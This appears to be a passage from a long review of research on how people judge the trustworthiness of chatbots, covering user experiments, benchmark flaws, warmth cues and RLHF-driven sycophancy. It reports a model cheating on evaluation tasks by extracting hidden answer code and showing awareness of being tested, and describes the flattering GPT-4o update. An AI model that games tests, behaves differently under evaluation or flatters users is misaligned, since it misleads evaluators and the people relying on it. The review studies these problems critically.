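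*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* proposes that a person's degree of confidence in an AI system's trustworthiness is justified only if she reached it by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce accurate degrees of confidence. Checking the system's answers and counting how many are right is such a process if she does it for long enough. Most people use quicker processes, and experiments can test how accurate those are.

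### From one question to another

Few people will ask a chatbot 99 questions about medicines and check every answer. Instead, they guess from its answers to some questions how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects such as law, literature and arithmetic. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

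For most pairs of questions picked at random, people saw no connection and did not change their estimates. To find more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model called BERT to predict when people would change their minds. Its predictions suggest that people react more to failure than to success. The average predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Everett and colleagues likewise report in their review that trust in an AI system falls quickly once people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they think are easy.

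Reacting more strongly to mistakes than to right answers can be rational. A user who has seen 30 right answers out of 30 should raise her estimate of the system's accuracy only from 0.969 to 0.970 if the next one is right, but lower it to 0.939 if it is wrong. She already expected a right answer, so she learns little from getting one.

People misjudge a language model when they assume that its abilities are related in the way a person's are. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 correctly answered a question about income and saving, and participants who saw this became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing in which position after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical puzzle.

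Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can leave its users worse off. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries them both may conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and that the second is good at mathematics in general. Suppose she has 100 questions in each of the three subjects, and gains 1 point for each right answer and loses 9 for each wrong one. She asks the first model only the arithmetic questions and gains 100 points. She asks the second model everything, gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and loses 700 points overall.

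Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing the beliefs that BERT predicted people would form with the answers that eight models gave. They scored the match from 0 to 1, giving more weight to wrong answers as the stakes rose. Each weight corresponds to how confident a user must be before relying on the model, as in Coleman's rule. The 90 percent row applies to the woman with the bad back.

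| Confidence needed before relying on the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90 percent | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95 percent | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99 percent | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at 50 percent and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

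The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 still had the best score at the 90 percent threshold. At 99 percent it was only 0.013 behind Alpaca, and the scores are based on a sample of 500 pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs. At that threshold a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly the average doubt that people would have about the answers a model gets wrong, and hardly depends on how many it gets wrong. For example, a strong model might get 20 questions in 100 wrong and a weak one 60. If people's doubts about these answers match the GPT-4 and Alpaca scores, and their chance of accepting a wrong answer equals their confidence in it, they will accept about 12 wrong answers from the strong model and about 36 from the weak one. The results do suggest that people are no better at guessing where a strong model will fail than where a weak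 one will.

All eight models are now several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise differently as they learn more about what language models can do. Their participants also saw only one answer before revising an estimate, whereas a regular user sees many.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users can also judge an answer by reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants got difficult multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others got short-answer trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

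Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The estimates of the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

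People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of how the researchers chose them. They picked questions that ranged from low to high model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated the models' accuracy here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own confidence distinguished them much better on the same questions.

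In a second experiment, another 179 people saw answers whose length and wording the researchers had varied. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. People therefore gave considerable weight to length, although it had no apparent validity as a cue to accuracy. Earlier research on automation found something similar. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, cite Wright and colleagues (2016) for the finding that too much detail in a machine's explanation can make people more inclined to assume that it is right.

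Participants who had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves went along with the model 82 percent of the time. Although the models were right only about half the time, this reliance was sensible if participants had to give some answer, because they mostly lacked the expertise to do better. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. If they could have declined to answer and mistakes had had serious consequences, following Coleman's rule would have meant declining much of the time.

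### Does it help to state uncertainty?

If a model's internal confidence is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right, it seems natural to pass it on to the user. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. People trusted the hesitant answers less. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

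But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could now see which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they had nothing better to replace them with. The woman with the bad back is better off, because she could phone the pharmacist if an answer about her painkiller was doubtful. Stated uncertainty is useful if the user has another source to turn to or can safely do nothing. The same presumably applies to a reminder to check an answer before acting on it, which wouldn't have helped people much if they knew too little to check.

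A chatbot would also have to report its confidence accurately. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that the confidence models state when asked is less accurate than the probabilities researchers read directly from them. Even these internal probabilities would often mislead a user, since in about a quarter of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher confidence.

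A single figure for a chatbot's overall reliability may have less effect. Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a short video in which an emergency worker asks a chatbot about the situation in a building. They told one group nothing about the chatbot's reliability and told a second group that it was about 75 percent correct. A third group got the same figure and saw colours marking how certain each part of an answer was. Average trust was similar in all three groups, between 4.7 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

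This doesn't mean that people ignore reliability, because the figure of 75 percent was close to what they already assumed. Viewers who had heard nothing about the chatbot's reliability put it at about 69 percent on average. The figure did make estimates less scattered. Many viewers also missed or forgot the information. Between 48 and 63 percent of those who had received it recalled doing so, as did about 16 percent of those who hadn't. A chatbot that was right only 40 percent of the time would be a better test, because an accurate figure would then contradict what people assumed. The study also measured only trust, and without a record of right and wrong answers it couldn't test whether people's trust was better calibrated.

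How a chatbot expresses doubt also seems to matter. Kellij and Kerstholt cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's confidence in a system, while "It's not clear, but" did not. They also cite Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), who found that colouring the uncertain parts of an answer made people more accurate when searching for information but did not change their ratings of the system's reliability.

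### When the evidence itself misleads

A user who doesn't want to test a chatbot herself can look up its scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. These scores can be misleading, because a benchmark can have faulty marking and a model's training data may have included the answers. She might expect the scores to be more reliable than her own impressions, since they involve hundreds of tasks and automatic marking.

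SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It consists of 500 real programming tasks, and a model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier one, with three reviewers per task, and removing the bad ones. The company abandoned it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. In one case the tests required a function name that the instructions didn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

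Flawed tests of this kind make models look worse than they are. OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in models' training data, which makes the models look better. These two errors tend to reinforce each other. A model trained on the original solution can reproduce the name that the hidden tests require, while an equally good model that wasn't trained on it fails. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. On such problems, the benchmark partly measures what a model has memorized.

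OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 percent of all tasks must have passed broken ones that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass. A buyer comparing two models a few points apart could easily choose the wrong one.

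Even when the tasks are sound, a score may depend on what the examiner counts as success. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. A 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

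| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This seems right for someone who wants working software, because code that passes by exploiting the test may not do the job. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could underestimate its ability. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A user who has checked few answers similarly relies on what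 she believed beforehand.

A 50 percent time horizon would also be the wrong figure for many users. Someone who gains 1 from a success and loses 9 from a failure would lose 4 on average by giving the model a task that it completes half the time. She needs the time horizon for a success rate above 90 percent, which will be considerably shorter.

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently then than in ordinary use, so its test results may be a weaker guide to how it will behave for users. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR therefore would not take much less misbehavior in a later model as reassuring in itself, because that model might just have become better at avoiding detection.

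### What a track record supports

Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time (Chen, 2021, *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*). A car's record on motorways is weak evidence of how it will do on a mountain track. Similarly, a chatbot's record supports predictions about how the same version will do on similar tasks under similar conditions.

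The woman's four earlier questions were about medicines, like this one, but she could check only the answers that a leaflet covered. Those are probably the easier ones, since a chatbot is more likely to be right about facts that appear in many public documents. If so, her record makes the chatbot look better than it is at the questions for which she most needs it. Answers that she never checked shouldn't count towards the record, even if they sounded right.

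A model's reliability can depend on how the user asks. METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a chatbot that answers a short factual question correctly may do worse in a long conversation that mixes the question with other worries. Benchmark scores are limited in the same way because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, even an ordinary evaluation assumes people will use the model on questions like those in the test.

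The hardest requirement to meet is that the version stay the same. Inie (2024) observes in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* that developers constantly update these systems, that a state-of-the-art model may be outdated within four to six months, and that most laypeople haven't had enough repeated experience to form a well-grounded opinion. A person who checks one answer a week needs about seven months to check 30, and by then she may be using a different model.

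Her old checks would still be some evidence about the new version, because a company is unlikely to replace a good model with a terrible one. Suppose all 30 answers were right and she counts each as half an answer from the new version. If she starts again from a uniform prior, she would estimate the new version's reliability at 16/17, or 0.94, and could still act on its advice about the painkiller. If she counts each as a quarter of an answer, the estimate falls to about 0.89, and she should check a few more answers before acting on it.

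## How do feelings raise or lower trust in an AI system?

A user who can check only a few of a chatbot's answers judges it partly by its manner. The kind word at the start of the reply may make the woman with the bad back feel calmer or think that the chatbot cares about her. Because it seems considerate, she may also suppose that it probably knows about medicines. Her feeling would then have raised her estimate of the chatbot's competence, and a questionnaire would probably record the result as rational trust.

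### Social responses to machines

According to a long-standing theory called *Computers Are Social Actors*, people apply social expectations to computers out of habit, even though they know the machines aren't people. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent attempt to repeat this research with desktop computers, which found narrower effects and suggested that people may respond more socially to technology that is new to them. Chatbots are newer and much better at conversation, so this result may not apply to them.

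Tone may also matter more when a user has little else to judge by. In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington thesis, Su points out that an AI adviser has no past relationship with the user to draw on. Su also cites research finding that people who are uncertain or know little about a subject rely more on cues they can easily notice. The woman can't judge the pharmacology in the reply, so she may rely more on whether it sounds kind.

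Feelings may also change how a user interprets later evidence. Jones, who regarded trust as an affective attitude, argued in 1996 that it affects how the truster interprets the other party's later actions. People who trust a friend tend to look for an innocent explanation when the friend lets them down, which makes their trust slow to correct.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 percent of its answers right. A user who is fond of it checks 300 answers and finds 60 mistakes, but she blames half of them on how she worded her questions and counts those answers as right. Her estimate of its reliability, calculated as (k + 1) / (n + 2) as before, is 0.90 instead of 0.80. Checking another 300 answers won't correct the estimate if she keeps making the same excuses.

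Some indirect evidence supports Jones's view. Shang and colleagues cite research on relationships between people in which affective trust withstood errors and short-term problems better than cognitive trust did. Mao et al. cite work suggesting that a human-like design may help trust in a machine survive a drop in the machine's reliability. But Su cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reporting that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after it makes a mistake, even if it outperforms humans.

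### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, measured how much a chatbot's manner affects trust. Their 115 participants, most of them of student age, each had 18 short exchanges about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence separately, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. For the other 57, they varied its *cognitive empathy* (working out what someone thinks or feels) and *affective empathy* (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

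The table shows how the ratings changed when the chatbot went from the minimal to the maximal level of each quality.

| Quality varied | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | −0.25 (not significant) | no detectable effect |

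Warmth raised trust about a quarter as much as competence did. The comparison looks fair because the instructions changed perceptions of warmth and competence by about the same amount.

Warm chatbots also seemed slightly more competent, and this could account for part of warmth's effect on trust. To estimate how much, assume that each point of perceived competence adds a fixed amount *a* to trust, that each point of perceived warmth adds a fixed amount *b*, and that nothing else matters. The first two rows of the table then give

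2.97a + 0.86b = 2.31

0.40a + 2.83b = 0.60

so *a* is about 0.75 and *b* about 0.11. On these figures, half of the 0.60 came from warm chatbots seeming more competent, and only the other half from warmth itself.

These values also fit the results for both kinds of empathy reasonably well. They predict that cognitive empathy would raise trust by about 0.6 points, compared with the 0.50 that Kadambi and colleagues observed. Nearly all of the predicted rise comes from perceived competence. The instructions to show cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood their point of view by only 0.31 points, so this result is probably weak evidence about empathy. For affective empathy, the predicted change in trust is close to zero, because the chatbot seemed warmer but a little less competent. This is only a rough check, since it uses figures from one group of participants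 to predict the ratings of another.

The null result for affective empathy comes from a weak test, because the most emotional replies scored only 0.90 points higher for shared feeling than the least emotional ones. A chatbot that expressed much more feeling might have affected trust.

Most of the gains in trust came from raising warmth or competence from minimal to medium. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.34 points, and going from medium to maximal warmth had no detectable effect. Few commercial chatbots are likely to be as cold or as inept as the minimal versions, so differences in warmth between real products may matter less than the figure of 0.60 suggests, and the same goes for differences in apparent competence.

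"Competence" in this experiment also means how capable and coherent the chatbot was instructed to be. Participants rated the chatbot from a few replies, without knowing which of its answers were right. The large effect of competence is therefore partly an effect of sounding competent. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that long explanations can impress people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

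The results suggest that people give warmth modest weight as a cue. A cue that people give little weight does little harm, even if it has no validity. The invented user in the earlier lens-model example gave warmth as much weight as checked accuracy, and her trust correlated with trustworthiness at 0.49. If she gave warmth only a quarter as much weight, the correlation would be about 0.64, almost the 0.65 she would get by ignoring it.

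### Does seeming human increase trust?

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to a system. Designers often encourage it by giving chatbots human names, faces and chatty manners. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested all three with 1,256 people who asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either the name "David" or a bot number, and either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer. It wrote in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one. None of these cues, alone or in combination, made a statistically significant difference to cognitive or affective trust.

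People who found the adviser more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude in their abstract that anthropomorphism increases both. But they randomly assigned only the names, pictures and styles, which had no detectable effect, and they couldn't assign people's impressions. Someone who is comfortable with machines, or who enjoyed the conversation, may rate the adviser as both more human and more trustworthy without either impression causing the other.

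The null result is also limited because the cues barely made the adviser seem more human. The friendly style raised perceived humanness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photo raised it by 0.20, and the name made no difference. In the study's regression, each extra point of perceived humanness was associated with 0.40 points more affective trust. If that relationship were entirely causal, the friendly style would have raised affective trust by only about 0.12 points, which could easily go undetected even in a sample of this size. So cosmetic changes like these probably have little effect on trust, but a chatbot that seemed much more human might have a larger one.

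How human an AI system seems may mainly affect whether people think it cares about them. Mao and colleagues showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant on a page discussing COVID-19 vaccines, then asked them to rate its intelligence, its resemblance to a person, and three aspects of its trustworthiness: ability, integrity and benevolence. People who thought it more intelligent rated it higher on all three. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who found it more like a person also thought it more benevolent.

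| Aspect of trustworthiness | Association with perceived intelligence | Further association with seeming like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.65 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Integrity | 0.49 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Benevolence | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The figures are standardised coefficients, so 0.34 means that one standard deviation more resemblance to a person went with about a third of a standard deviation more benevolence. Mao and colleagues varied whether the assistant displayed one function or three and whether it gave reasons for its output, but not how human it seemed, so these figures are correlational. Neither change reliably affected any of the three ratings. Giving reasons appeared to raise benevolence, but the effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants gave the assistant an average of 5.40 out of 7 for ability and only 2.61 for resemblance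 to a person, so they evidently didn't need to find it human to think it able.

In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, too, the quality that made a chatbot seem more human was not the one that most raised trust in it. Warmth made the chatbot seem 1.31 points more human but raised trust by only 0.60 points, while competence raised trust by 2.31 points and had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed.

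A human manner can also put people off. Reani and colleagues cite a banking study by Aubel and colleagues in which people's sense of risk did not change steadily as the agent looked more human. They relate this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that something almost human makes people uneasy. They also suggest that in finance an emotional tone may look like salesmanship. The woman with the bad back might take the chatbot's kind word as salesmanship if she had just read that its owner sells painkillers.

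### When feelings count for more

Someone who asks for emotional support may give much more weight to warmth than someone who asks about history. When Shang and colleagues tested their scale on written scenarios set in medicine, taxis, fitness training and tutoring, each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.88 more points of general trust, and each additional point of affective trust with 0.25 more. They then showed 44 people two conversations in which a user told an AI assistant about feeling lonely. For these conversations, the figures were 0.55 for cognitive trust and 0.49 for affective trust.

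The more caring of the two assistants scored 0.95 points higher for affective trust on a seven-point scale and 0.80 points higher for cognitive trust. This result makes sense because kindness is part of what a lonely person trusts an assistant to provide. But the sample is small, and people's answers about the two kinds of trust are so closely related that it is hard to separate their effects.

Discussing a personal topic with a chatbot doesn't seem to be enough to raise trust in it. In an experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, participants talked with chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Those who discussed relationships or healthy living felt closer to the chatbot than those who discussed biology or history (2.51 versus 1.68) and found it more human, but they did not trust it more.

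Feelings may also count for more when a system seems less competent. In another study, Shang and colleagues had 168 people read conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict, which ChatGPT wrote to inspire high or low cognitive trust and high or low affective trust. Writing meant to inspire high cognitive trust raised general trust, as did writing meant to inspire high affective trust, with coefficients of 2.73 and 1.68 respectively. But adding warmth made little difference unless cognitive trust was low.

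If Shang and colleagues' result held generally, it would be worrying, because warmth would raise trust most in the systems that seem least capable. But in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth added about as much to trust in an inept chatbot as in a capable one. The results may differ because Kadambi and colleagues' participants asked their own questions and dealt with the answers, while Shang and colleagues' participants read somebody else's conversation. It is unclear which result to believe until someone repeats one of these experiments.

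Shang and colleagues also included a separate questionnaire on moral trust, which did not predict general trust once they controlled for cognitive trust. In their own scale, the pairs dishonest/honest and unfair/fair fall under cognitive trust, along with reliability and competence, while affective trust is measured with pairs such as apathetic/empathetic and rude/cordial. A high affective trust score therefore means that people find an assistant polite and caring, not that they think it is honest.

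Affective trust may grow with repeated use. In *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026), 40 people each had three conversations with a small social robot called Navel. Each time, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card, and the robot discussed what the symbols on it might mean. The robot was expressive and supportive with half the participants, used their names and remembered what they had said before, while with the other half it was neutral and had no memory.

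Average affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Cognitive trust did not change significantly. The robot was equally capable each time, so people may have judged its competence in the first few minutes and seen no reason to change their minds. The growth in affective trust did not differ significantly between the two versions of the robot, but with only 20 people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. If the growth was real in both groups, familiarity alone may have produced some of it.

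The robot's manner had a clearer effect. Affective trust averaged 5.07 in the friendly version and 4.36 in the neutral one. Cognitive trust averaged 4.63 and 4.30, but that difference was not statistically significant. Ning and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that social cues enhance both kinds. They also used the same cards in the same order for everyone, so a more appealing third card could explain the rise over time. The session took only about 45 minutes, so we can't learn much from it about someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year.

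Belief in the paranormal was related to cognitive trust only among people who met the friendly robot. Ning and colleagues suggest that sceptics may have thought the robot was promoting mysticism. If so, its friendliness led them to judge it by its apparent association with mysticism, and such judgments could lower trust as well as raise it.

### From ratings to behaviour

All of these results are ratings, and a participant risks nothing by rating her trust in a chatbot five out of seven. She may still be reporting real trust, but people who say they trust a warm chatbot may not act on its advice when they have something to lose.

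In Su's experiment, 227 people read about a woman who asks a chatbot either how to protect her online account or how to respond to changes in mask-wearing on her bus. The chatbot gave the same advice in either a precise or a supportive style. The supportive style raised affective trust, while the precise style had only limited effects on cognitive trust. Cognitive trust was the strongest predictor of following the advice, and affective trust predicted it only when the risk was low.

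That suggests people discount their feelings when a mistake would be serious, which would be reassuring, but the participants only read about Anna's risk and faced none themselves. Anna's age also varied with the risk. She is in her sixties or seventies in the dangerous stories and a student in the safe ones, and readers may have different views about how an older woman and a student should treat a chatbot's advice. The study also didn't assign the two kinds of trust at random, so other differences between readers could explain why only one kind predicted following the advice.

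The financial experiment also gives some support to this idea. Reani and colleagues asked participants how risky it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation. People with more cognitive trust thought it less risky, but people with more affective trust did not. In one analysis, those with more affective trust thought it slightly more risky than people who had equal cognitive trust and found the adviser equally human. However, participants only gave their opinions about the risk and didn't invest any money.

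On this evidence, the woman with the bad back would probably rate a kind chatbot as a little more trustworthy than a curt one that seemed equally competent. We don't know whether she would be more likely to take the painkiller. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same medical or financial advice in a warm or a neutral style, letting them gain or lose real money by following it, and counting how many did.

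Short experiments may also miss the people who are most affected. Kadambi and colleagues cite a 2025 *Newsweek* report of a survey in which nearly a third of Americans said they had been in an emotionally intimate or romantic relationship with an AI system. Many described distress when the system's behaviour changed or when something reminded them that it was artificial. The proportion seems high and depends on what people counted as intimate, but the distress is hard to explain if users regard these systems only as sources of information. Kadambi and colleagues also cite a BBC report about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after developing an intense relationship with a chatbot.

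A person can be attached to a chatbot without trusting it. She may love talking to it and still look up everything it says about medicines. But if losing the chatbot would upset her, she has a motive to excuse its mistakes, and Jones's account predicts that she will often do so. The experiments described here were too short to test this. Researchers would need to follow users of a warm and a neutral chatbot for months, then have both chatbots start making the same mistakes and see which group noticed first.

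## Does a warm manner say anything about reliability?

A user who is fond of a chatbot may excuse its mistakes, and the harm this does her depends on how many mistakes chatbots with a warm manner make. Between people, kindness is often a sign of reliability. If a neighbour asks a woman about her bad back, remembers what she said and asks again a week later, he probably wishes her well, since few people would take that trouble for someone they didn't care about. A swindler could do it for an afternoon but would find it hard to keep up for years. A neighbour who wishes her well also has a reason not to call a painkiller safe unless he believes it is.

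Even between people, warmth is a better guide to motives than to accuracy. A kind person may know nothing about drug interactions, and kind people also shade the truth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites research on how people soften bad news and tell white lies to protect a relationship.

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues that an AI system's manner isn't a good guide to whether it can be trusted. He thinks evolution has tuned people's sense of trust to subtle signs that most people find hard to fake. Liars, for instance, get nervous and struggle to act normally. AI systems don't share that history, so there is no reason to expect the same signs from them. Developers also train these systems to imitate human language and win human approval, so a system can behave as a trustworthy person would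 without being trustworthy. Krueger grants that AI systems have one advantage over people, because researchers can look at the computations behind an answer, even if they struggle to understand them.

People rely on signs such as a warm manner anyway, both with AI systems and with each other. Everett and colleagues report that people judge character from minimal cues, often automatically, and that irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them.

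Krueger offers no measurements. Taken alone, his argument suggests that warmth is roughly unrelated to reliability, as does Schlicker and colleagues' point about human-like manners. Warmth would be a sign of lower reliability only if the way developers produce it also caused mistakes.

### How training can reward a pleasing manner

Developers train many chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which in its basic form has three steps.

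1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one.
2. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters pick.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

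None of these steps requires anyone to check that an answer is true. A rater who doesn't know the subject may pick the answer that reads better or sides with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Training on such choices encourages *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

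A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose the woman asks about the painkiller and makes it clear that she hopes for a yes, but the correct answer is no. The untrained chatbot would say yes 20 percent of the time. The raters know little about medicines, and 55 percent of them prefer the yes. The gap between the scores is then ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, ideal training gives

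new odds of a yes = old odds × e^(0.20/β).

After training, the chatbot would say yes 23 percent of the time with a strong penalty (β = 1) and 65 percent of the time with a weak one (β = 0.1). The same process can also make a chatbot more accurate. If the raters had known a little more, so that 55 percent of them preferred the answer no, training with the weak penalty would have cut yes answers to about 3 percent.

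*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general version of this result. Roughly, training makes a chatbot agree with users more if, among the answers it already tends to give, the agreeable ones score higher on average. As a remedy, the paper proposes taking the models that agree with users no more than the chatbot did before training and choosing the one closest to the normally trained model. In the example, that would keep the share of wrong yeses at 20 percent, which is better than 65 but still too high.

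### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because of this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

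The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user feels about an answer when she reads it, and the woman would give her rating before she took the painkiller.

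OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model before the release seemed to like it. The best warning came from expert testers who work with these models for a living, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was good, and later called this the wrong decision.

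OpenAI gave no error rates, so we don't know how much less accurate the updated model was. The company also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But the case shows that users can approve of a model that its developer soon judges unfit for use.

### Do people trust a chatbot more for agreeing with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

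The table shows how much higher people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the chatbot took their side. The first column of figures comes from one of the two experiments with imagined disputes.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's capability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
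| Trust in its morality | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants often described the chatbot that sided with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have taken its agreement as evidence of good judgement. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends.

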